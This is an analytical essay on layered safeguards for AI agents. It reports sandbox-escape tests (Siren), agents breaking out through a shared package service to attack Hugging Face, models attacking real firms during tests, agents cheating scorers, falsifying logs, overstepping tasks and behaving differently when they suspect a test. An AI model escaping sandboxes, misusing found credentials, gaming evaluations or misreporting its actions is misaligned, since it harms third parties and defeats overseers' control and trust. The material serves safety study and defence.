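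Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Vetting and stricter filters may have kept offenders away from them. But only selected organisations had access to Mythos models, and Fable 5 was released to the public in June, less than three months before the period ended.

Usage policies also do little about harm that no person intended. The owner of the assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym booking had broken no rule, and closing the account would have punished the wrong party. A written rule can prevent such harm only if someone gives it to the agent.

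### Siren, a test of temptation

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested what Anthropic's models do when a sandbox fails to contain them. SandboxEscapeBench, the earlier test of container escapes, told agents to escape and measured their skill. Siren measures whether an agent escapes without being asked, so it tests disposition, the tendencies a model has acquired from training.

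The researchers built 26 sandboxes of five types, from light separation between programs to full virtual machines. Each had a configuration mistake or a publicly known flaw that was easy to find, so that a low score would not simply reflect a lack of skill. They left bait outside the sandboxes that would help with the task: an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. A second sandbox around the whole experiment kept it away from real systems.

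The agent received a routine maintenance job, which was sometimes impossible to finish without leaving its environment. Extra text made leaving more tempting by stressing urgency, the consequences of failure or the need for a thorough search, but never gave permission to leave. Claude wrote and tested these passages, and Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or authorised an escape. The combinations produced more than 1,700 scenarios, and six models were tested on all of them without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

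Siren records three kinds of agent behaviour. The first is "reaching outside", which means looking at, opening or trying to open anything beyond the boundary. The second is then using the bait. The third and most serious is misaligned use, which means using the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows.

| Model | Reached outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% |
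| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given here | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given here | 25.8% |

The four recent models left the sandbox quite often but rarely went on to serious misuse. In a typical case of misuse, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it after concluding that its task allowed this. The researchers take such behaviour as a sign that the model put its task ahead of security.

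A separate escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios supports this finding. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that Mythos 5 used outside material in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 5.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5.

### How far training explains the improvement

Anthropic had given its newer models extra training against crossing boundaries. O'Rahilly told Wired that this could be a driving factor, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026). The company does not think the training accounts for everything, and Infobae reports that it does not fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2, whose use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning.

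O'Rahilly also noted that models reason about whether to give in, which may partly explain why smarter models give in less often. But greater capability cannot be the whole reason, because Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models, misused the bait far less often than Mythos 5, which is so skilled that the company restricts it to vetted partners.

One clear advantage of a trained disposition over a classifier is that it is present wherever the model runs. A wrong label left Anthropic's biology filters off its contractors' work for eleven months, but such an error could not have removed the model's own training. However, a trained disposition, like a trained refusal, leaves the agent's skills intact. Further training can weaken it, and an operator cannot inspect it as an administrator can inspect a list of permissions.

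An agent's own behaviour matters more as agents get better at finding flaws in their sandboxes. Suppose that 5 per cent of a company's sandboxes have a gap and that the agent always finds it. If the agent misuses what it reaches outside the sandbox 25.8 per cent of the time, as Mythos 5 did, about 1.3 per cent of tempting tasks end in misuse (0.05 × 0.258). At 1.6 per cent, the highest rate among the recent models, the figure is 0.08 per cent. Halving the number of faulty sandboxes would halve either figure, so sound sandboxes still reduce misuse when the model behaves better.

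### Six rules, a reporting tool and a classifier

Anthropic tried three measures that an operator could add without retraining the model. The simplest was a passage in the system prompt that described the sandbox and set six rules. The rules barred the agent from reading host files outside its workspace, using credentials that did not belong to the task, and sending data to unapproved destinations. They also required the agent to stop and say so when it needed something it had not been given.

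Another measure gave the agent a tool for reporting a flaw to the people in charge of the sandbox. A companion tool showed whether another model had already reported it. The last measure was the command classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which the researchers tested by replaying the episodes of misuse.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Description of the sandbox and six rules | Reaching outside fell by 68–96%, to about 2% or less in the recent models but only to nearly a quarter of scenarios in Mythos 5 |
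| Reporting tool | Reaching outside fell by 7–33 percentage points |
| Reporting tool and view of earlier reports | Recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios |
| Command classifier | Blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96–100% of misuse episodes |
| Rules, reporting tools and classifier together | Reaching outside fell to 0–3.7%, and misaligned use to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5 |

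The classifier's score probably overstates its reliability, because Anthropic had tuned the classifier on the same episodes. It missed 17 per cent of real overeager actions in the company's earlier test. The replay also covered only shell commands, and some of Claude Code's tools, including its file readers, bypass the classifier.

The combined result is impressive, but it does not show that the rate of misuse is zero. Even if all the scenarios were independent, finding no misuse in 1,700 of them would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 0.2 per cent. The scenarios share 26 sandboxes, so they are not independent, and the true rate could be higher. The protection also lowered two of the models' completion rates by about nine percentage points on tasks that they could have done without leaving the sandbox.

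### Why a written rule works so well on an agent

Administrative controls in a workplace depend on people's continuous effort, and people may skip the manual or take shortcuts. An agent receives its system prompt at the start of every job, and an operator can give the same prompt to thousands of copies at once. The agent's developer has also trained it to follow instructions more thoroughly than any employer can train its staff.

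Siren's scenarios suggest a further reason. Much of the reaching outside came from agents misunderstanding what the task permitted. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points. But removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. With a clear rule, the agent doesn't have to guess what is permitted.

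The rules and the reporting tool also gave the agent an acceptable option when it was stuck. Without them, an agent with an impossible task could only give up or use the gap. The same reasoning lies behind machine guards that do not hinder the work.

### Why it gives no guarantee

The effect of the same six rules varied widely between models. In the recent models, they cut the rate of reaching outside roughly tenfold or more, which would meet the usual threshold for a layer of protection. Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios with the rules in place. Since the rules reduced the rate by at least 68 per cent in every model, its rate without them must have been roughly three-quarters or more. An operator who switches models therefore cannot assume that the same prompt will still work.

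A process engineer would also not count the rules as an independent layer of protection, even one credited with only a tenfold reduction in risk, because the same model that misjudges whether it may leave the sandbox has to interpret and obey the rule against leaving.

Even an agent that reaches outside in only 2 per cent of tempting situations has about a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 independent ones, whereas a correctly closed gap would stop it every time.

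A rule also covers only the situations its author thought of, as Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip showed. An agent can apply a rule too widely, as the OpenAI agent did when it suppressed safety alerts.

The description of the environment can be wrong. Anthropic runs most of its cybersecurity tests without an internet connection and tells the model so. In the tests where its models broke into real companies' systems, a configuration error had left the connection open. A model that relies on such a false statement may do more harm than one told nothing, because it has a reason to think real targets are simulated.

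Siren also did not include an attacker. A prompt injection can include a claim that the rules no longer apply, but Siren's extra text only tempted the agent. The 68 to 96 per cent reduction is therefore evidence about an agent's own overreach, not about how well the six rules would hold up against hostile instructions.

### How much weight the Siren figures can bear

Anthropic warns that the rates do not estimate how often agents escape in real use. Every sandbox had an easy way out and every scenario had bait, while most real jobs have neither. The figures are more useful for comparing models and measures, because all six models faced the same scenarios.

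The models' suspicion that they were being tested complicates even these comparisons. According to Clubic, the recent models raised this possibility in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29 and 36 per cent. The models that suspected more also misbehaved less, and Anthropic cannot tell whether suspicion made them cautious or training produced both. O'Rahilly says other experiments suggest that Claude behaves more responsibly when it believes a situation is real. If that holds here, the rates overstate the problem, but Siren's results alone cannot show whether it does.

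Anthropic also designed the scenarios, defined misuse and tested its own models. Since releasing Haiku 5.5, it has published Siren results in its system cards and used them in release decisions, which gives it a reason to want good scores. A test by outsiders, using sandboxes Anthropic had not seen, would be much stronger evidence.

According to Faisal, the company's lesson is that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren cannot support that claim, because every wall in it had a hole that the researchers chose because it was easy to find. Anthropic itself advises continuing to configure and repair the sandbox, since the added measures only make an escape less likely. The six rules are still worth including in almost any system prompt. They take up only a few lines, and they help most when the agent finds a gap that nobody knew about.

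## How safeguards fail together

Security engineers call combining several safeguards "defence in depth". Each layer is meant to stop what another misses. The more often the layers fail on the same occasion, the less well this works.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose a sandbox and a classifier each fail 1 per cent of the times they are needed. If their failures are independent, they fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of those times, or once in 10,000.

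A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a power cut that silences an alarm and stops the emergency pump. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. If each of two layers has a failure probability of Q, the model assumes that a fraction β of those failures comes from a shared cause and affects both layers, while the rest occur independently. The probability that both layers fail is then approximately

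βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 1 per cent and β at 10 per cent, this gives 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.11 per cent. That is nearly eleven times the rate for independent layers, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90 per cent of the total.

The second layer therefore cuts failures by a factor of about nine instead of 100, just short of the tenfold reduction that process engineers expect from a layer of protection. A third layer exposed to the same cause would lower the joint failure rate only from 0.108 to 0.100 per cent, whereas three fully independent layers would all fail only once in a million.

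β is hard to estimate. For agents, the public evidence is a few incidents that companies disclosed because something had gone wrong, and that sample is too small and selective to calculate a value from. The incidents do show which causes the layers shared.

### The Hugging Face breach, safeguard by safeguard

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent was supposed to run in a sandbox with no internet access.

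METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning suggests they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

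| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers, production system prompts and automatic review of commands | Absent by design, so that the test would measure the models' full ability |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Not running on these tests |
| Sandbox | Failed: two agents took control of the virtual machine around it |
| Egress control | Blocked a direct connection, then failed when the agent went through a shared service |
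| Separation between agents | Failed through the same service |
| Staff observations in late May and an alert on 27 June | Gave warnings, but the tests continued |
| Alert on 5 July | Led to repairs, but the tests resumed two days later |
| Alert on 19 July | Led staff to stop the tests |

The shared service supplied software packages. OpenAI provided it partly as a safeguard, so that agents would not have to contact public package sites directly. But many agents used it with the same credential, and it could make outside connections. Agents could leave one another messages there without exploiting any flaw. They could also reach the internet through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

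Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

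On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood the significance of the message board. Monitoring had recorded and flagged the behaviour, and people had read the alerts, but they did not understand them and act in time.

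The alert that ended the tests concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It came 54 days after agents had first reached the internet through the service, and staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. Hugging Face's own safeguards had already stopped the attack on that company, which, according to METR, cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company had used language models to sort its security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the attack.

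### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six took place in test environments run by a partner, Irregular. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

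Anthropic had deliberately left out its classifiers and its usual misuse monitoring, for the same reason as OpenAI. The models kept their safety training, but it stopped the attack in only one of the three incidents, when an internal research model concluded that its target was real. Even that may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time.

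Nothing at Anthropic or Irregular raised an alarm during the runs, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package stayed in a public software repository for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it before the repository's security system removed it. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abort its task after it could no longer reach its target, but the test included no way for it to stop.

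Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### What the missing safeguards would have caught

Anthropic later ran several safeguards on the transcripts of the three main incidents.

| Safeguard | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Research model |
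|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers from Fable 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode's command classifier | Blocked | Blocked | Mostly missed |
| Monitor that reads reasoning afterwards | Flagged | Missed | Flagged |

The cybersecurity classifiers would have stopped every run within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions openly described an attack. That result is weak evidence of how well they would catch an agent that starts with an ordinary job. A second check is more informative because it scored only the models' actions. Each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model reached the internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But these classifiers could not have protected the tests, because they would have blocked the exercises themselves.

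Auto mode and the reasoning monitor each missed a different incident. Mythos 5's claim that the internet was simulated misled the monitor, but it could not mislead auto mode's classifier, which does not see an agent's explanations. Together they would have caught all three incidents, although the monitor would have found the research model's attack only after it had happened. Three incidents are too few to establish that the two fail independently, but the result is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that safeguards complement each other best when they use different information.

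OpenAI also tested the safeguards it had left out. In preliminary experiments, its production system prompt and the software around the models could cut their tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99 per cent. Automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

Multiplying such results to get a tiny overall risk assumes that the layers fail independently. The figures also come from the companies themselves, because METR's investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards are.

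### One configuration, vendor, team or model

In Anthropic's tests, one misunderstanding defeated two safeguards, because it left the network open and made the prompt's claim about the environment false. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, so the prompt no longer fails for the same reason as the sandbox.

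All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, Irregular, which also ran the tests in which OpenAI's models got online through a misconfigured environment. An outside tester can provide an independent view of a model, but if several developers hire the same one, a single mistake in its methods can affect them all.

A single team's decision can also remove several layers of protection at once. To measure the models' full ability, the team ran them without OpenAI's classifiers, production prompts and automatic review. The sandbox therefore had the least backup from other safeguards just when it held models with strong hacking skills and instructions to use them.

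The alerts at OpenAI also shared a weakness, since each depended on staff recognising a kind of event they had not seen before. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A second alert adds little if it goes to people who will misjudge it for the same reason they misjudged the first.

The monitoring that finally detected the intrusion was also exposed to it. Less than three hours after the alert on 19 July, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. If they had obtained those credentials earlier, they might have been able to interfere with the alert. Defenders therefore need to control a monitor from outside the systems it watches.

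The underlying model was another common cause, because hundreds of agents that are copies of one or two models do not make independent decisions. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. An operator who relies on each agent's good behaviour should therefore expect many copies to misbehave for the same reason.

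A fault in one layer can also weaken another over time. The research model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings or improvising ways to communicate, and that this probably made them more likely to think of using the message board during the tests. The leaky sandbox had therefore probably weakened the model's own restraint before it let agents out in July.

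Shared models can also complicate an investigation. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples it saw were small tests, but its automated search had missed several others. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

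### From weakened tests to deployed products

Both companies stress that these tests did not resemble their products. The agents had instructions to attack something, often had an impossible task and, in OpenAI's case, sometimes had far more time to reason than customers can buy. The tests also ran without classifiers, so the incidents are not evidence of how often classifiers fail.

Evidence about the safeguards that were running carries over much better. A company that uses a shared package service for an ordinary coding agent is just as exposed to a flaw in that service, and its staff could just as easily dismiss an alert. Hugging Face was a deployed service with its normal defences in place, and agents still ran code on 41 of its production machines. That is direct evidence of what such agents can do to a real target, regardless of which safeguards their developer had switched off.

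The rate at which agents attempt such attacks carries over least. In Anthropic's simulated version of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated some part of the situation as fake.

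Some models showed the same tendency outside hacking exercises, when Anthropic gave them ordinary software and data jobs that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. These tests show that a company's agent might look for a way out when it gets stuck, but the company cannot use the percentages to predict how often.

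Real deployments also do not always have the full set of safeguards. For example, biology filters were missing from the work of Anthropic's contractors. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. The Hugging Face attack involved a deployed model as well as an experimental one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using with more safeguards.

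### More layers, or less hazard

OpenAI concluded from the breach that no single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. Anthropic's incidents also show this need, because one setting was wrong and no other safeguard blocked the attacks. If somebody had checked the connection before each run, or a monitor had ended any run that went online, the attacks would probably not have happened. A second layer is often worth having even if its failures are partly correlated with those of the first, because a ninefold reduction in failures is still large.

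The main objection to defence in depth is that a company may add weak layers instead of removing the hazard. Suppose three layers each fail 20 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together 0.8 per cent of the time. If β is 10 per cent, meaning that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three, they would fail together about 2.6 per cent of the time (0.02 + 0.18³). A single layer that fails 1 per cent of the time would then be more reliable than all three combined, and removing the connection that creates the hazard would be safer still.

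Extra safeguards can also create new hazards. OpenAI's package service was meant to reduce agents' contact with the internet, but agents reached the internet through it. One of the systems that ran Mythos 5's package belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware, and the scan gave the agent the company's credentials.

Safeguards can obstruct one another. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. The company had to use an openly available model on its own computers instead. The filters are meant to stop attackers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without them.

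OpenAI could also have removed much of the agents' reason to misbehave by dropping any impossible tasks from the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping the impossible ones would hardly have weakened the test, since a task that no model can complete does not help to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

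After the breach, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented its incidents. In both cases, removing the connection would have been better than adding another filter to the agent's traffic.

But Anthropic thought it had already removed the connection. A company can be wrong about having removed a hazard, and it needs another safeguard to reveal the mistake. The objection is convincing when layers are used instead of a feasible removal, but not when they check whether the removal worked.

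Anthropic's rules for its testing partners require both a sandbox and a monitor. The sandbox has no internet connection by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation. The partner also confirms that the task is solvable and has the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. During the test, a monitor that has been given the permitted scope watches the network and the model's reasoning and actions, and ends the run if the model exceeds that scope. A mistake in the sandbox's settings would not disable the monitor unless both depended on the same faulty configuration.

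## What changes when the hazard is a learned system

The agents that broke into Hugging Face searched for gaps in their safeguards, which a mower blade never does. Engineers developed the hierarchy of controls for blades, tanks and chemicals, and its order rests on five assumptions that they seldom need to state:

1. Someone can locate the hazard.
2. Someone can check that it is gone.
3. The hazard does not respond to the barrier.
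4. The hazard stays the same after the barrier goes up.
5. Rules are weak because people forget them.

Industry has exceptions to all five, and the way engineers handle those exceptions helps to show how far the ranking can apply to agents.

### Locating the hazard

Some hazards exist only in combination, unlike a mower's blade or a tank of hot solvent, which an inspector can point to. Bleach and an acidic cleaner are fairly safe in their own bottles, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. Chemical plants therefore check both what each substance can do alone and which substances could mix.

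A dangerous skill is harder to locate than a tank or a credential. An administrator can list the accounts an agent can use, but Anthropic could not separate Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws from its general ability with code. Filtering training data removes precise technical knowledge much better than it removes simple tendencies.

Harm can also come from a combination of ordinary things. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give more detail on the cancelled gym booking. The user was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the assistant could move him up. The gym's normal screens did not let customers remove one another, but the agent found the underlying function and called it directly to cancel a stranger's booking. When the user told it to restore the booking, it could not. The unprotected function did little harm while customers used only the normal screens,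 and the agent is useful because of its skill with web services.

Developers may also learn how large a hazard is only after they have built it, whereas a chemist can calculate how much heat a reaction will release before running it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. After further investigation, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold for critical cyber capabilities.

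### Checking that the hazard is gone

A technician can use a gas meter to confirm that a drained tank is empty, and the gas behaves the same whether or not the meter is there. Some products behave differently when they are tested. In 2015 US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. The instruments were accurate, but the results were a poor guide to how much the cars polluted on the road.

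A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to, for example because a scenario looks artificial. Lu and Bengio warn that a capable agent might detect an evaluation, alter its behaviour or conceal what it can do. In Siren, Anthropic's test of tempting sandboxes, some models raised the possibility that they were being tested in up to two-thirds of scenarios.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share q of scenarios and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in a share r of all scenarios, its rate when it suspects nothing is

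r / (1 − q)

With r at 1 per cent and q at 60 per cent, that rate is 2.5 per cent. With q at 95 per cent, it is 20 per cent. Running more scenarios reduces random error but not this bias.

A model may instead behave worse when it believes nothing is real. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded real malicious software while writing that it was in a simulation. A tester who knows only that the model suspected a test therefore cannot tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

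This problem affects the evidence for every kind of safeguard, because at least some of that evidence comes from watching what a model does.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | How suspicion weakens the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | The model fails at dangerous tasks | It may be holding back |
| Permission limit | The agent finds no way around the limit | It may not have looked as hard as it would in use |
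| Sandbox | A skilled agent fails to escape | It may not have tried everything it could |
| Classifier | The filter catches most harmful actions | The agent may attempt different actions in real use |
| Monitoring | The agent's reasoning contains no harmful plan | The agent may leave out what a tester would look for |
| Written rules | The agent obeys them | It may obey only when it expects a check |

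Permission limits are affected least, because a tester can send a forbidden request from an ordinary script and the software that checks it will respond as it would to the agent. A script can also confirm that a sandbox has no internet connection. But finding unknown flaws requires a person or a model that is really trying to find them.

Agents can be observed at work, much as European regulators now measure car emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. Lu and Bengio propose a silent monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. It never questions the agent or writes anything the agent can read, so the agent has less to notice. Such a monitor would give better evidence than a staged test, but the evidence would come only once the agent could do real harm.

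### A hazard that responds to the barrier

A mower's blade turns the same way whether or not the mower has a deck, but a burglar who finds the front door locked responds by trying the windows. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a "threat" as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. Security against intruders is best measured by the effort needed for the easiest way in, not by how often a lock fails at random, because strengthening the door adds nothing while a window is open.

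An agent can behave like an intruder without malice, because it treats an obstacle to its task as another problem to solve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of the model before its public release. The UK institute told GPT-6 Astra to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and used other language models to simulate everything it interacted with. The model sometimes went beyond the task and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects. It also used fake accounts to post comments arguing against accurate security reviews.

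GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked. An approval step can therefore fail even when the agent uses it, if no person is there to refuse the request.

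The argument for removing access is stronger when the hazard searches for gaps, because an agent cannot persuade its way through a connection that does not exist. But the removal has to cover every route. A mower cannot replace a blade that someone has removed, whereas an agent denied a password may find a copy in a file. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection and still got out through the service that supplied their software packages.

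### A hazard that outgrows its barrier

A mower deck that fits the blade this year will fit it next year. A runaway chemical reaction is less stable because its heat speeds it up, which releases more heat. Engineers can contain some runaway reactions, as with Hendershot's pressure vessel, because the chemistry limits how high the pressure can go. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for a language model, and developers replace the model behind the same safeguards every few months.

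AISI found that the rate of unrequested attacks changed greatly between model versions. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software it relies on, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. Help Net Security gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 completed none. A company that had tested only GPT-5.5 would therefore have had no completed attack to warn it of the risk. When AISI explicitly limited the task to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

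AISI considers the main limitation of these results to be the model's awareness of the simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also designed to block such attacks. The percentages therefore do not predict how often Astra would attack in ordinary use, but they show that one model's record is a poor guide to how the next model will behave.

OpenAI reports an apparently opposite result from a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for higher-severity misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls Astra better aligned but acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits its tests. Both results could be right, because one test used coding work and the other used a hacking exercise in which an attack might help. If so, the same upgrade could call for weaker safeguards on one job and stronger ones on another.

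A model's skill can also change quickly. In December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

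The test made the attack easier in several ways. No person or AI system was responding to intrusions, one of Windows' protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security team. The result is still a clear case of decay, because the model that always failed and the model that always succeeded faced the same network defences.

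AISI also measures the length of cybersecurity task, in expert working time, that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then surpassed the projection. If a barrier would take an expert M times as long to defeat as the longest task a model can now manage, and the doubling time is D, the barrier's margin lasts about

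D × log₂ M

A barrier's eightfold margin would last 24 months at the older rate and 14 at the newer one. The calculation is only illustrative, because a barrier may have a shortcut its owner does not know about.

Chemical plants review their safeguards before they change a process, and companies can do the same before they change a model. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing and ran new automated attacks. Such a review works best on failures already seen. AISI says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is still an urgent and open technical question. Engadget reports that the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, which in effect means an analysis stays current for about a year.

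### Why rules are weak

Even in industry, a worker may forget what the manual says about clearing a jammed machine, or may deliberately remove a safeguard, as chain-saw users did when the guard was in their way. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, relays the view of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, so reducing it means changing that environment.

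An agent can be given rules and still break them. Lu and Bengio quote the reasoning of one agent before the attack on Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking, and it concluded, "We should continue." The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study tried to get around clear rules on cybersecurity tasks, using shortcuts, workarounds and explicitly prohibited actions.

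Written rules therefore stay near the bottom of the ranking for agents, but for a different reason, so they need a different remedy from the reminders that help forgetful people. An agent needs a rule that leaves little room for interpretation, a task it can finish, and something acceptable to do when it gets stuck, which Siren's six rules provided.

### Whether to keep the ranking

The case for keeping the ranking starts with its record in other industries. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply established safety principles to AI because those principles have held up over time in dozens of industries. They divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A chemical plant can reduce these, respectively, by using less dangerous substances, building far from towns and giving its workers protective clothing. A company with an agent can withhold a credential, keep the agent away from strangers' messages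 and back up its files.

An incident at AISI supports this view on access. AISI says it ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. Some of the agents attacked real targets on the internet. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, and Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The agents could not have attacked anyone on the internet without a connection, which is consistent with Kletz's maxim.

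Ziosi and colleagues question whether anyone can rank safeguards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) before seeing how they perform. The ranking used in engineering assumes that measures built into a product are likely to keep working. In AI, the closest equivalents are changes to the training data or the model. Filtering the training data removes only some capabilities. Unlearning can look successful until an attacker reverses it, so a company may release a model with more confidence than the evidence supports. Monitors and filters, which sit lower in the ranking, can also become outdated as models and their users change.

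This is a convincing argument against crediting a safeguard for its category alone, but Ziosi and colleagues treat it as an open problem, not a reason to abandon the hierarchy. They try to follow the hierarchy in their own review, which runs from training data down to the wider ecosystem. The review excludes security, the field that covers most work on credentials and permissions, so their doubts apply mainly to changes inside the model. A company can know in advance that an agent without a payment card number is less likely to misuse the card than one that has the number and is told not to use it.

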